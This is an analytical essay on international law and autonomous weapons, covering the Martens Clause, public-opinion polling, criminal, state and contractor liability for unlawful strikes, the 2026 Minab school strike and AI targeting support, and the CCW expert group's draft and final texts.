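The International Court of Justice had its best opportunity to settle the question when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No treaty banned them generally at the time. In its advisory opinion, which does not bind states, the Court held that the Martens Clause is customary law and applies to every state. It added that the clause had been "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". It also said that IHL applies to weapons its drafters did not know, covering those "of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The experts on autonomous weapons copied that phrase into their 2025 draft.

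But the Court relied on the clause only to confirm that IHL governs nuclear weapons. It found their use "scarcely reconcilable" with that law's requirements but declined to say that every use would be illegal. In particular, it reached no definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival was at stake. Since the clause did not produce a ban on nuclear weapons, a court seems unlikely to ban a drone using the clause alone.

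Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen's dissent contains the most careful argument that the Martens Clause could itself limit weapons no treaty names. He reasoned that since the Court accepted the clause as a rule of customary law, it must require something of states, and a reminder of other rules would require nothing. He also relied on the word "remain", arguing that people can only remain under the protection of humanity and public conscience if those principles already have legal force. The Belgian delegate's change of mind in 1899 also supported his reading. Customary law would have protected civilians with or without the declaration, so a declaration that only restated it would have given the delegate no reason to change his mind.

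Shahabuddeen also wrote that a court should identify the public conscience by consulting authoritative sources, above all the General Assembly, which had unanimously called for the elimination of atomic weapons in 1946 and condemned nuclear war in 1983 as "contrary to human conscience and reason". He treated the views of states as evidence of the public conscience, even without the proof customary law requires that states believed a specific legal ban existed. He thought the public conscience could change over time, so the clause might allow a method of warfare in one age and prohibit it in another.

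Shahabuddeen's reading fits the text better than Britain's, but it gives judges a great deal of power. He denied that he was turning public opinion into law, saying that a court would only be making a finding of fact. But the court would still have to decide which resolutions count and how much dissent would disqualify them. His answer to the *Lotus* principle would also be less useful against autonomous weapons than against nuclear ones. He wrote that the 1927 court could not have had in mind a freedom to annihilate mankind, and a drone that shoots riflemen poses no threat on that scale.

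Cassese had a chance to apply his view as presiding judge in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a case before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) about a massacre of Bosnian Muslim villagers. The tribunal said that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, because international practice does not treat them that way. It said judges should turn to them when a rule of IHL is not precise or strict enough. The tribunal then held that custom forbids reprisals against civilians, even though little state practice supported such a rule. It reasoned that, under the Martens Clause, a widespread conviction that a rule is necessary can count for more than practice. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* contends that the judges were justifying a rule rather than identifying one that already existed.

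A footnote in the judgment describes a more modest use of the clause. In 1950 a Belgian court-martial used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to decide what the "laws of humanity" prohibited, and concluded that hanging a prisoner from a pulley by hands tied behind the back was torture. The court relied on a document that states had already endorsed, which is much easier than determining what the public conscience requires for a new technology.

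In *The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?*, published the same year, Cassese described the clause as a diplomatic device for ending the deadlock of 1899 and did not accept that it had created two new sources of law. He agreed that it has a role in interpretation and that it lowers the amount of state practice needed to prove a custom. The lower threshold could matter for autonomous weapons. If governments overwhelmingly came to believe that the law forbids machines to target people, a court might recognise a ban without waiting decades for practice to accumulate.

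Calling for a treaty to ban a weapon can weaken the claim that it is already banned, because governments that demand a new treaty don't necessarily believe the weapon is already illegal. The International Court of Justice similarly observed that if customary law had already banned nuclear weapons, the General Assembly could simply have said so, without having to work out how general rules applied.

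### The argument for a ban

*Heed the Call*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because international humanitarian law addresses them only in general terms. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have envisioned a robot that decides when to use force.

The report derives two requirements from the principles of humanity, humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity. Humane treatment takes compassion and ethical judgement. A machine feels no pain and cannot sympathise with people who do, and programmers cannot anticipate every situation in which restraint might save a life. On respect for life and dignity, Human Rights Watch relies on Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who argued that people become "zeros and ones" in a weapon's sights when nobody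 deliberates about killing them. On this view, dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, so even a perfectly accurate weapon could violate it.

The Human Rights Watch report cites opinion polls, statements by scientists and religious leaders, and the positions of governments as evidence of public conscience. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 had called for a binding instrument. The report concludes that states should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, so it uses the clause mainly as a reason to write new law. It cites as a precedent the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 after campaigners had appealed to humanity and conscience.

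The argument from compassion would also count against artillery shells. *Heed the Call* treats the weapon as an "actor" that must itself comply with the principles of humanity, but a shell has no compassion either, and nobody thinks that makes it illegal. The law applies to the people who fire it, and the 2025 draft takes the same approach to autonomous weapons. The argument from dignity avoids this problem because it concerns what the humans have failed to do. But a gunner shelling a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it. Anyone who condemns the drone but not the shell has to explain why deciding to attack a known trench is a sufficiently human decision, while approving a target profile for use over the next several hours is not. The time and distance between the decision and the death probably make a moral difference, but it seems to be one of degree.

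Critics also dispute that the clause applies at all. It covers only cases that treaties do not, and Schmitt and other defenders of existing law say the targeting rules already cover autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that general coverage isn't enough and that the weapons need specific law. By that reasoning, the clause might apply to almost every new weapon, since hardly any has a rule of its own when it first appears. The clause's limit to cases outside treaties could also hurt campaigners later. If a treaty permitted autonomous weapons under certain conditions, they would find it difficult to invoke the clause against a use the treaty allowed.

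No court has yet banned a weapon based on the clause alone. In 1963 the Tokyo District Court found that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, but it relied on established rules, including the one against unnecessary suffering. States have usually outlawed weapons by treaty. This record is evidence against reading the clause as a ban that applies without a treaty, but it does not weaken the more limited argument that humanity and conscience are good reasons to negotiate one.

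### Polling the public conscience

The research company Ipsos ran the largest polls on autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports on an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. An average of 61% opposed using such weapons, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019) reports almost identical figures for late 2018. Opposition was 56% in 2017, when Ipsos polled a slightly different set of countries.

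These averages cover a wide range. In 2018, opposition reached 78% in Turkey, while 50% of respondents in India supported the weapons. The 2020–21 survey still found majorities against the weapons in countries that were developing them, including 58% in Russia and 55% in the United States, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 66% of opponents said the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical failures. Those moral objections are closer to the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause than a preference given without reasons would be.

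The question described weapons under review by the United Nations that could select and attack targets "without human intervention", but not what they would be used for or whether an enemy had them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether such details matter in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), by giving Americans randomly assigned descriptions of the circumstances before asking their views. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when they would protect US troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying in a talk that once adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

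Horowitz was responding to Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, whose 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans had found 55% opposed. Opposition was 73% among active-duty military personnel, although a sample of that size can't have included many of them. Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) rejected Horowitz's experiment as a test of the clause. Someone may think a weapon is wrong and still want their own army to have it once the enemy does, just as people who condemn torture sometimes approve of it when told about a ticking bomb. The experiment shows that opposition gives way under pressure, but not that opponents had no moral objection to begin with.

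Later research suggests that part of the opposition is practical. *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023) tested how concerns about accidents, responsibility and dignity influenced Americans' attitudes, and found that those attitudes depended strongly on how error-prone people believed the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. People who object mainly to errors might accept a more reliable weapon, so their objection is a weak reason for a permanent ban.

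The newest large survey is less favourable to campaigners than the earlier polls. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from one to seven (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The item described a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, which probably sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to find people. The researchers expect an offensive version would have met more principled opposition.

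They also asked whether respondents thought it morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Respondents who thought so were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted respondents' answers about four times as strongly. The moral objection was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. The sample did not include Russia, Israel, India or Ukraine.

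The surveys show that people are more uneasy about autonomous killing than about other military uses of AI, but they do not show the near-universal revulsion that Shahabuddeen thought he could establish for nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch accepts that polls are not enough, because wording affects the answers and respondents may not be thinking morally. It gives more weight to experts who have studied the subject, but experts who sign open letters are self-selected. Shahabuddeen preferred to rely on formal acts of states, which is easier for a court to apply, though a government may vote against what most of its citizens believe. The clause does not specify which of these kinds of evidence to follow, or how large a majority is needed to establish the public conscience.

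### Outside armed conflict

The version of the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I protects "civilians and combatants" in war, so a person injured by a driverless car or defrauded with an AI-generated voice can't rely on it. Neither can someone shot by a police robot in peacetime, whose case falls under human rights law and domestic law.

The ideas behind the clause have had some effect in peacetime. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". But the duty concerned a known, deadly danger, and it fell on a state. Extending it to a company's software would take a separate legal argument, which the case does little to support.

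Environmental lawyers have tried to extend the clause. In 2000 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private organisations, passed a non-binding resolution urging states to adopt a version that would protect the biosphere wherever international agreements did not. The UN's International Law Commission included an environmental Martens Clause in its 2022 principles, but these cover environmental protection only in relation to armed conflicts. Someone could draft a similar provision for AI, but states would have to agree to it too, while domestic courts can already apply negligence law when no statute fits.

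### A clause for both sides

Defenders of existing law can cite the clause as proof that autonomous weapons have always been subject to law. If the old principles cover every future weapon, the lack of a treaty does not leave a gap. Russia's lawyers told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that restrictions on the means of warfare "definitely also extend to nuclear weapons", and Russia now takes a similar position on autonomous weapons.

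Supporters of a treaty can point to the clause's original wording. In 1899 it was to apply "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", so its drafters expected states to keep writing rules. Treaty supporters can also cite the Court's observation that new means of combat had made some specific prohibitions necessary, including those on expanding bullets and poison gas. Defenders of existing law can cite the same observation, because the Court added that these new means had not called the older principles into question. The experts could agree to repeat the clause in their 2025 draft partly because doing so committed neither side to a view of what it prohibits.

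## Who answers for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon

Neither the targeting rules nor the Martens Clause settles who goes to prison, or who pays, when an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for whether it is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Its position paper does not cover how a court would enforce that accountability.

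As a test case, a colonel orders the launch of the truck drone from the earlier example, and a lieutenant enters the target profile and sends the drone up for six hours. Both have received notice that civilians will be evacuating through the district. In the sixth hour, the drone destroys a civilian truck and kills the family inside. The launch is unlawful because both officers should have planned for the evacuation.

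### The operator

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

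A lieutenant who chose the profile in order to kill fleeing families would meet that test, even though the drone picked the particular truck. But the lieutenant in the example only wanted to destroy army trucks. Forgetting about the evacuation would be careless, but article 30 requires more than carelessness for a conviction.

It is harder to convict a lieutenant who is reckless, meaning one who sees a serious risk to civilians and launches anyway. In 2007 an ICC pre-trial chamber, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, accepted that someone has the necessary intent if they foresee a likely crime and reconcile themselves to it. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case required the accused to foresee the crime as virtually certain. Under current case law, the ICC would probably acquit a reckless operator.

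The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower threshold. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it interpreted the word "wilfully" in article 85 of Additional Protocol I and held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness. The same lieutenant could therefore be guilty under customary law but not under the Rome Statute.

By the sixth hour in the truck example, each strike had a 40% chance of hitting a civilian truck, which is far from virtual certainty. Eight of the 20 trucks were civilian, so if the drone struck five different trucks, the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck was about 95%. A prosecutor could argue that an officer who knew this also knew that civilians would die. But if a commander sends out 60 drones to make one strike each, with an error rate of only 5%, the chance of at least one mistake is also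 about 95%. Judges would hesitate to adopt a rule that made everyone who runs a large air campaign a war criminal. The prosecutor would also still have to show that someone directed an attack against civilians, not merely that some civilians were bound to die.

National military law also covers lesser degrees of fault. A US service member, for example, can commit dereliction of duty through simple negligence. But usually only the armed forces that carried out the strike can bring such a charge.

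### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The prosecution has to show that the commander knew, or should have known, that those forces were committing crimes or were about to, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities.

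The drone is not a subordinate in this sense. The ICC can try only human beings, and a crime under its statute requires a state of mind that a drone doesn't have. The colonel can't discipline the drone or hand it over to prosecutors. The lieutenant is a subordinate, but if the lieutenant lacked the intent for a war crime, there was no war crime for the colonel to prevent or punish. The words "should have known" lower what the prosecution must prove about the colonel's awareness of a crime, but somebody must still have committed one.

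Prosecutors could instead charge the colonel directly for ordering the attack, but they would then have to meet article 30's requirement of near certainty. Their case would be stronger if the colonel kept using the drone after reports that it was hitting civilians, since each report would make the next death easier to foresee.

### The state

A state can be responsible for the family's deaths even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts widely treat the articles as customary international law, though they are not a treaty. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so the launch is attributable to the state even if the officers exceeded their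 orders.

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the rules "shall, if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, contains nearly the same rule. This route suits autonomous weapons because a claimant doesn't have to work out whether the lieutenant, the colonel or a programmer made the decisive mistake.

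The claimant does have to show a breach. Suppose there had been no evacuation, and the drone had hit the family because of a software fault that careful testing would not have revealed. The rules on precautions require only what is feasible, and the army may have done everything feasible. Many lawyers would say no violation occurred. If they are right, the state would owe the survivors nothing.

Even when there is a breach, the claim normally belongs to the victims' government. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm Ugandan forces had done there, including deaths and injuries. Congo had filed the case in 1999, and the Court could hear it only because both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

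### Why civilians seldom collect

Survivors who sue on their own behalf face sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued in another state's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts against claims over Nazi war crimes. It held that the gravity of the violations did not affect that immunity.

Whether an attacking state can be held liable in its own courts depends on how far it has agreed to be sued. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the government but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military" in wartime. Civilians harmed in US operations have mostly had to rely on condolence payments, which the government makes voluntarily and without admitting liability.

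That leaves the company that built the weapon. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court created the government contractor defence, which protects a supplier from a design claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government.

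Lower courts then used the combatant-activities exception to create a broader protection. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and the makers of Aegis, the ship's computerised radar and weapons system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to the people at whom the military directs force. Iran had also taken the United States to the International Court of Justice under civil aviation treaties. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

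The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that broader protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The blast left the soldier Winston Hencely permanently disabled. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man and had let him check out tools that he didn't need for his job and used to build the bomb. A lower court held that federal law barred Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities in wartime. The justices reversed that ruling by six votes to three. A contractor is protected when the government told it to do what the victim complains of, but the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct.

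The opinion doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning would help some claimants against AI suppliers and not others. If the army approved the truck drone's target profile knowing its error rate, the strike reflects the military's own decision and the supplier would probably be protected from the claim. A claimant would have a better chance against a supplier that sold its standard image-recognition model and didn't disclose that it knew the model tended to mistake buses for army trucks in dust. The Court noted that the *Boyle* defence generally doesn't cover stock products, or defects that the government's specifications didn't address. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* quotes a lawyer's advice that contractors will now have to link the challenged conduct closely to a specific federal policy. That could be difficult for a general-purpose model whose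 behaviour nobody specified in detail, but it would be easier if the military had retrained the model.

Foreign civilians would still be in a weaker position than Hencely, an American soldier who sued over a breach of the Army's own instructions. They would have to prove that the software caused the strike, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the records they need. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders. An AI supplier would have good reason to do the same. Congress could also shield AI suppliers, as it did contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

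### The accountability gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the classic statement of the argument that no one can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Sparrow, a philosopher, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, and they can't control what it learns after it leaves them. Its commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the choice. The machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

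Human Rights Watch made the legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). It examined criminal liability, command responsibility and civil suits against soldiers and manufacturers, and found that each would usually fail for reasons like those above. It argued that victims would get neither justice nor compensation, that nothing would deter future killings, and that states should therefore ban fully autonomous weapons.

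Michael Schmitt and other defenders of existing law reply that people still build the weapon, approve it and decide to launch it. If nobody answers for a death, they blame missing evidence or a government's unwillingness to prosecute, problems that also occur with ordinary weapons. In October 2015, for example, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Although humans chose the target and fired, the US military brought no criminal charges. It disciplined 16 service members administratively and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It paid the families of the dead about $6,000 each.

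Evidence is a problem even when a government is willing to hold someone responsible. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. Legality depends largely on what commanders knew and expected at the time, and the attacking military holds most of that information.

Kunduz shows that the gap exists even without autonomy, but autonomy can widen it. Investigators could ask the gunship's crew what they had seen and why they fired, and different answers might have supported a prosecution. With the drone, nobody saw the family's truck before it was struck, so investigators have to ask what the officers knew at launch. That knowledge was more general, which makes a charge that requires near certainty harder to prove.

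Sparrow's argument is most persuasive for machines whose behavior nobody can predict. But a person still chooses to launch such a weapon, and the ICRC thinks these weapons are already unlawful. The Rome Statute, however, has no general crime of recklessly using a dangerous weapon, so the critics have identified a real gap in criminal law. The gap is older than autonomous weapons, but autonomy widens it. State responsibility has no equivalent gap for the original truck strike, because the breach is clear, but the survivors have no court to hear their claim.

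### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, even if no one proves fault. She argued that criminal law was designed for deliberate wrongs, while autonomous weapons will mostly cause accidents, which domestic legal systems handle through tort law. States choose whether to deploy these weapons and can insist on better ones, so the cost would fall on whoever could most easily reduce the harm.

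The family in the evacuation would have a straightforward claim, but the family killed by the undetectable software fault might not, if a tribunal decided that an unforeseeable accident was not a violation. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states compensate civilians for harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful, and whatever weapon caused it, which would cover the second family too.

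The broader version also avoids skewing the choice of weapon. If states had to pay automatically for a drone's mistakes but not for an artillery barrage, a commander might choose the barrage even where it would kill more people. Under either version, governments might come to treat compensation as a price for killing civilians. States would also have to consent, and those that now avoid paying under article 91 have little reason to join a scheme that makes payment easier to obtain. They might, however, accept a fund with fixed awards and no finding of guilt.

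### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Other counts differ, and none is final.

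Much of what happened at the Minab school is reasonably clear. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* reports that the building once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but that a wall separated the two by 2016 and recent satellite images showed play areas and painted walls. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated data. Human Rights Watch said these findings showed a violation of the laws of war that could not be excused as a blameless mistake.

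AI's role in the strike is much less certain. The US military uses Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images and other intelligence and proposes targets. On March 11 the head of US Central Command confirmed that American forces were using AI to process data for the campaign, according to Amnesty International, but that does not show whether AI was used on this target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The belief of Petraeus, a retired general, that a human made the final call is an opinion, not evidence from the inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief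 executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond this. According to the newsletter itself, Bloomberg listed reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts.

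Maven recommends targets to people, who decide whether to strike, and a cruise missile then flies to the target they have given it. So even if Maven did recommend the school at Minab, it was not acting as an autonomous weapon, and Sparrow's problem of a machine that chooses its own victims doesn't arise. Investigators should be able to identify who prepared and approved the target. Targeting software can still make a prosecution harder, because an officer who trusted its recommendation may never have become aware of a risk to civilians, and recklessness requires that awareness.

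The UN mission nevertheless found recklessness. It concluded in September that the United States had failed to update its intelligence and had struck the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, a far lower standard than a criminal court would require, and its report is not legally binding.

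The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and some independent lawyers also doubted the reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The finding of awareness is the easiest to challenge, since the best evidence of what American officers knew is in Pentagon files. A prosecution at the International Criminal Court is unlikely in any case, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute and recklessness would probably not satisfy its article 30.

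The Pentagon has been conducting its own inquiry since March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and, citing CNN, that the military delayed a related intelligence review. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing the Pentagon to publish the results. It had still not done so by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). So far, Minab fits the view that when no one is held accountable, it is more often because governments withhold accountability than because the machines make it impossible.

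The mission called for full compensation, but the United States has not accepted responsibility and does not appear to have paid the families anything. Under Crootof's proposal, the families could claim without seeing the Pentagon's files or proving what Maven recommended. Under existing law, they depend on Iran to negotiate for them or find a court with jurisdiction. The aviation treaties Iran used after Flight 655 don't cover a school, and in 2018 the United States announced it was ending the friendship treaty on which Iran had based other cases.

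## What a treaty on autonomous weapons would add

The draft elements on autonomous weapons that the CCW's experts provisionally agreed in December 2025 could change how armed forces build, test and use these weapons. They contain no right to compensation and no new crime, so a reckless officer who launched the truck drone would be no easier to convict. A treaty would not have given the families in Minab a court to hear their claims, and the strike there falls outside the definition that diplomats are discussing.

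States first discussed autonomous weapons in informal CCW meetings in 2014, and the expert group has met since 2017. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, reported the group's main conclusion so far: states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, a rule that applies to every weapon. States then asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without saying whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, organised 30 days of formal meetings around a draft that he kept revising.

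### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". It applies even if a person set the weapon's target parameters beforehand, so it covers the truck drone.

Much of the draft restates IHL. The draft prohibits using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and requires distinction, proportionality and precautions. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I already has these duties. Repeating them would matter mainly for states outside the protocol, which could no longer dispute whether the rules bind them as custom.

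Other clauses specify what the general rules require. One forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Article 51 of the protocol already requires attackers to limit effects, and this clause makes explicit that they must also be able to foresee them. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it, such as limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements.

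For the truck drone, this would partly settle the dispute over whether the law limits how long and over what area a weapon may search. A government could no longer easily argue that time and area were only circumstances to consider. But the draft gives no numbers, so one army could set a limit of one hour and another six, and both could say they had complied. The draft also introduces the list with "should", which in a treaty normally signals a recommendation.

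The rest of the draft goes further than IHL clearly does now. Existing law prohibits using an unlawful weapon, and article 36 requires states to review new ones, but no general rule forbids making or storing a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. Under the draft, states would have to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such autonomous weapons. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

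The draft also asks states to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. The weapon must also be unable to significantly change its own mission parameters through real-time learning. If engineers modify how a weapon selects targets, the state should review it again. The ICRC would derive several of these measures from the existing duty to take precautions, so it is disputed whether they add to the law or only spell out what it already requires.

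### The ICRC's two proposed additions

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the version of the elements that in den Bosch circulated in July as a basis for negotiations, but proposed two more provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

One proposed rule would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The rule would ban a drone that targets riflemen, even on a front with no civilians. It would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even though the weapon might kill the crew, because it responds to the vehicle.

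The ICRC doubts that such weapons could spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and warns that they might breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The risk of spread is a good answer to the objection that a ban would prohibit some lawful attacks. The riflemen drone was lawful only on generous assumptions about its software and where it was used, and few of those assumptions would hold once other people had it.

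The other proposal would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which are unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike. The December draft asked states to restrict use to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as the same limit, but the clause was gone by July.

This limit would not completely solve the truck problem, because a drone that searched only for a model built for the army could still hit one that a civilian had bought second-hand. The limit protects well against changes of use but less well against civilian objects that look like military ones.

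Both proposals would restrict armies more each year if AI widens the range of targets that autonomous weapons attack, as Sari (2026) and the ICRC expect. In Ukraine, soldiers often travel on motorcycles and in civilian cars. The ICRC's rule would bar autonomous drones from attacking those vehicles or soldiers on foot. An army under attack has an obvious reason to refuse both limits, so states have reason to agree on them in peacetime, before they come to depend on such weapons.

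### From the July draft to the September report

The experts' final meeting began on August 31. With a day and a half left, in den Bosch introduced a revised report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further.

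The text was weakened further on the final day, when the US and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The group adopted its report in the early hours of September 5. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version lacks references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also shrank from international law as a whole to IHL, which leaves out the human rights law that governs police use of force.

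| Provision | Relation to existing IHL | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons incapable of lawful use | Restates it | Kept |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Specifies it | Not among the reported deletions |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Specifies it | Not among the reported deletions |
| Predictability and reliability | Specifies it | In the July draft, absent from the final report |
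| Explainability and traceability | Adds to it | In the July draft, absent from the final report |
| Use only against military objects | Adds to it | Gone by July |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful weapons | Adds to it | Removed by September 3 |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Adds to it | Absent from the final report |

The pattern is fairly clear. States kept what they had already accepted elsewhere and lost most of what was new.

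Some deletions matter more than others. The words "predictable" and "reliable" entered the text after the December draft. If the clause on anticipating effects survives, a commander still cannot lawfully use an unpredictable weapon, since nobody could anticipate what it would do. Traceability is harder to replace, because without a record of why the drone struck the family's truck, investigators can ask only what the officers knew at launch.

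IANS also reports that the two delegations deleted a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The deletion would be a large loss if the provision required a person to check each target, but it may have required less than the news reports suggest. It may have been a later version of a clause in the December draft, which had no rule that a person check each target. The clause called only for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging functions, an assessment a commander could arguably make before launch.

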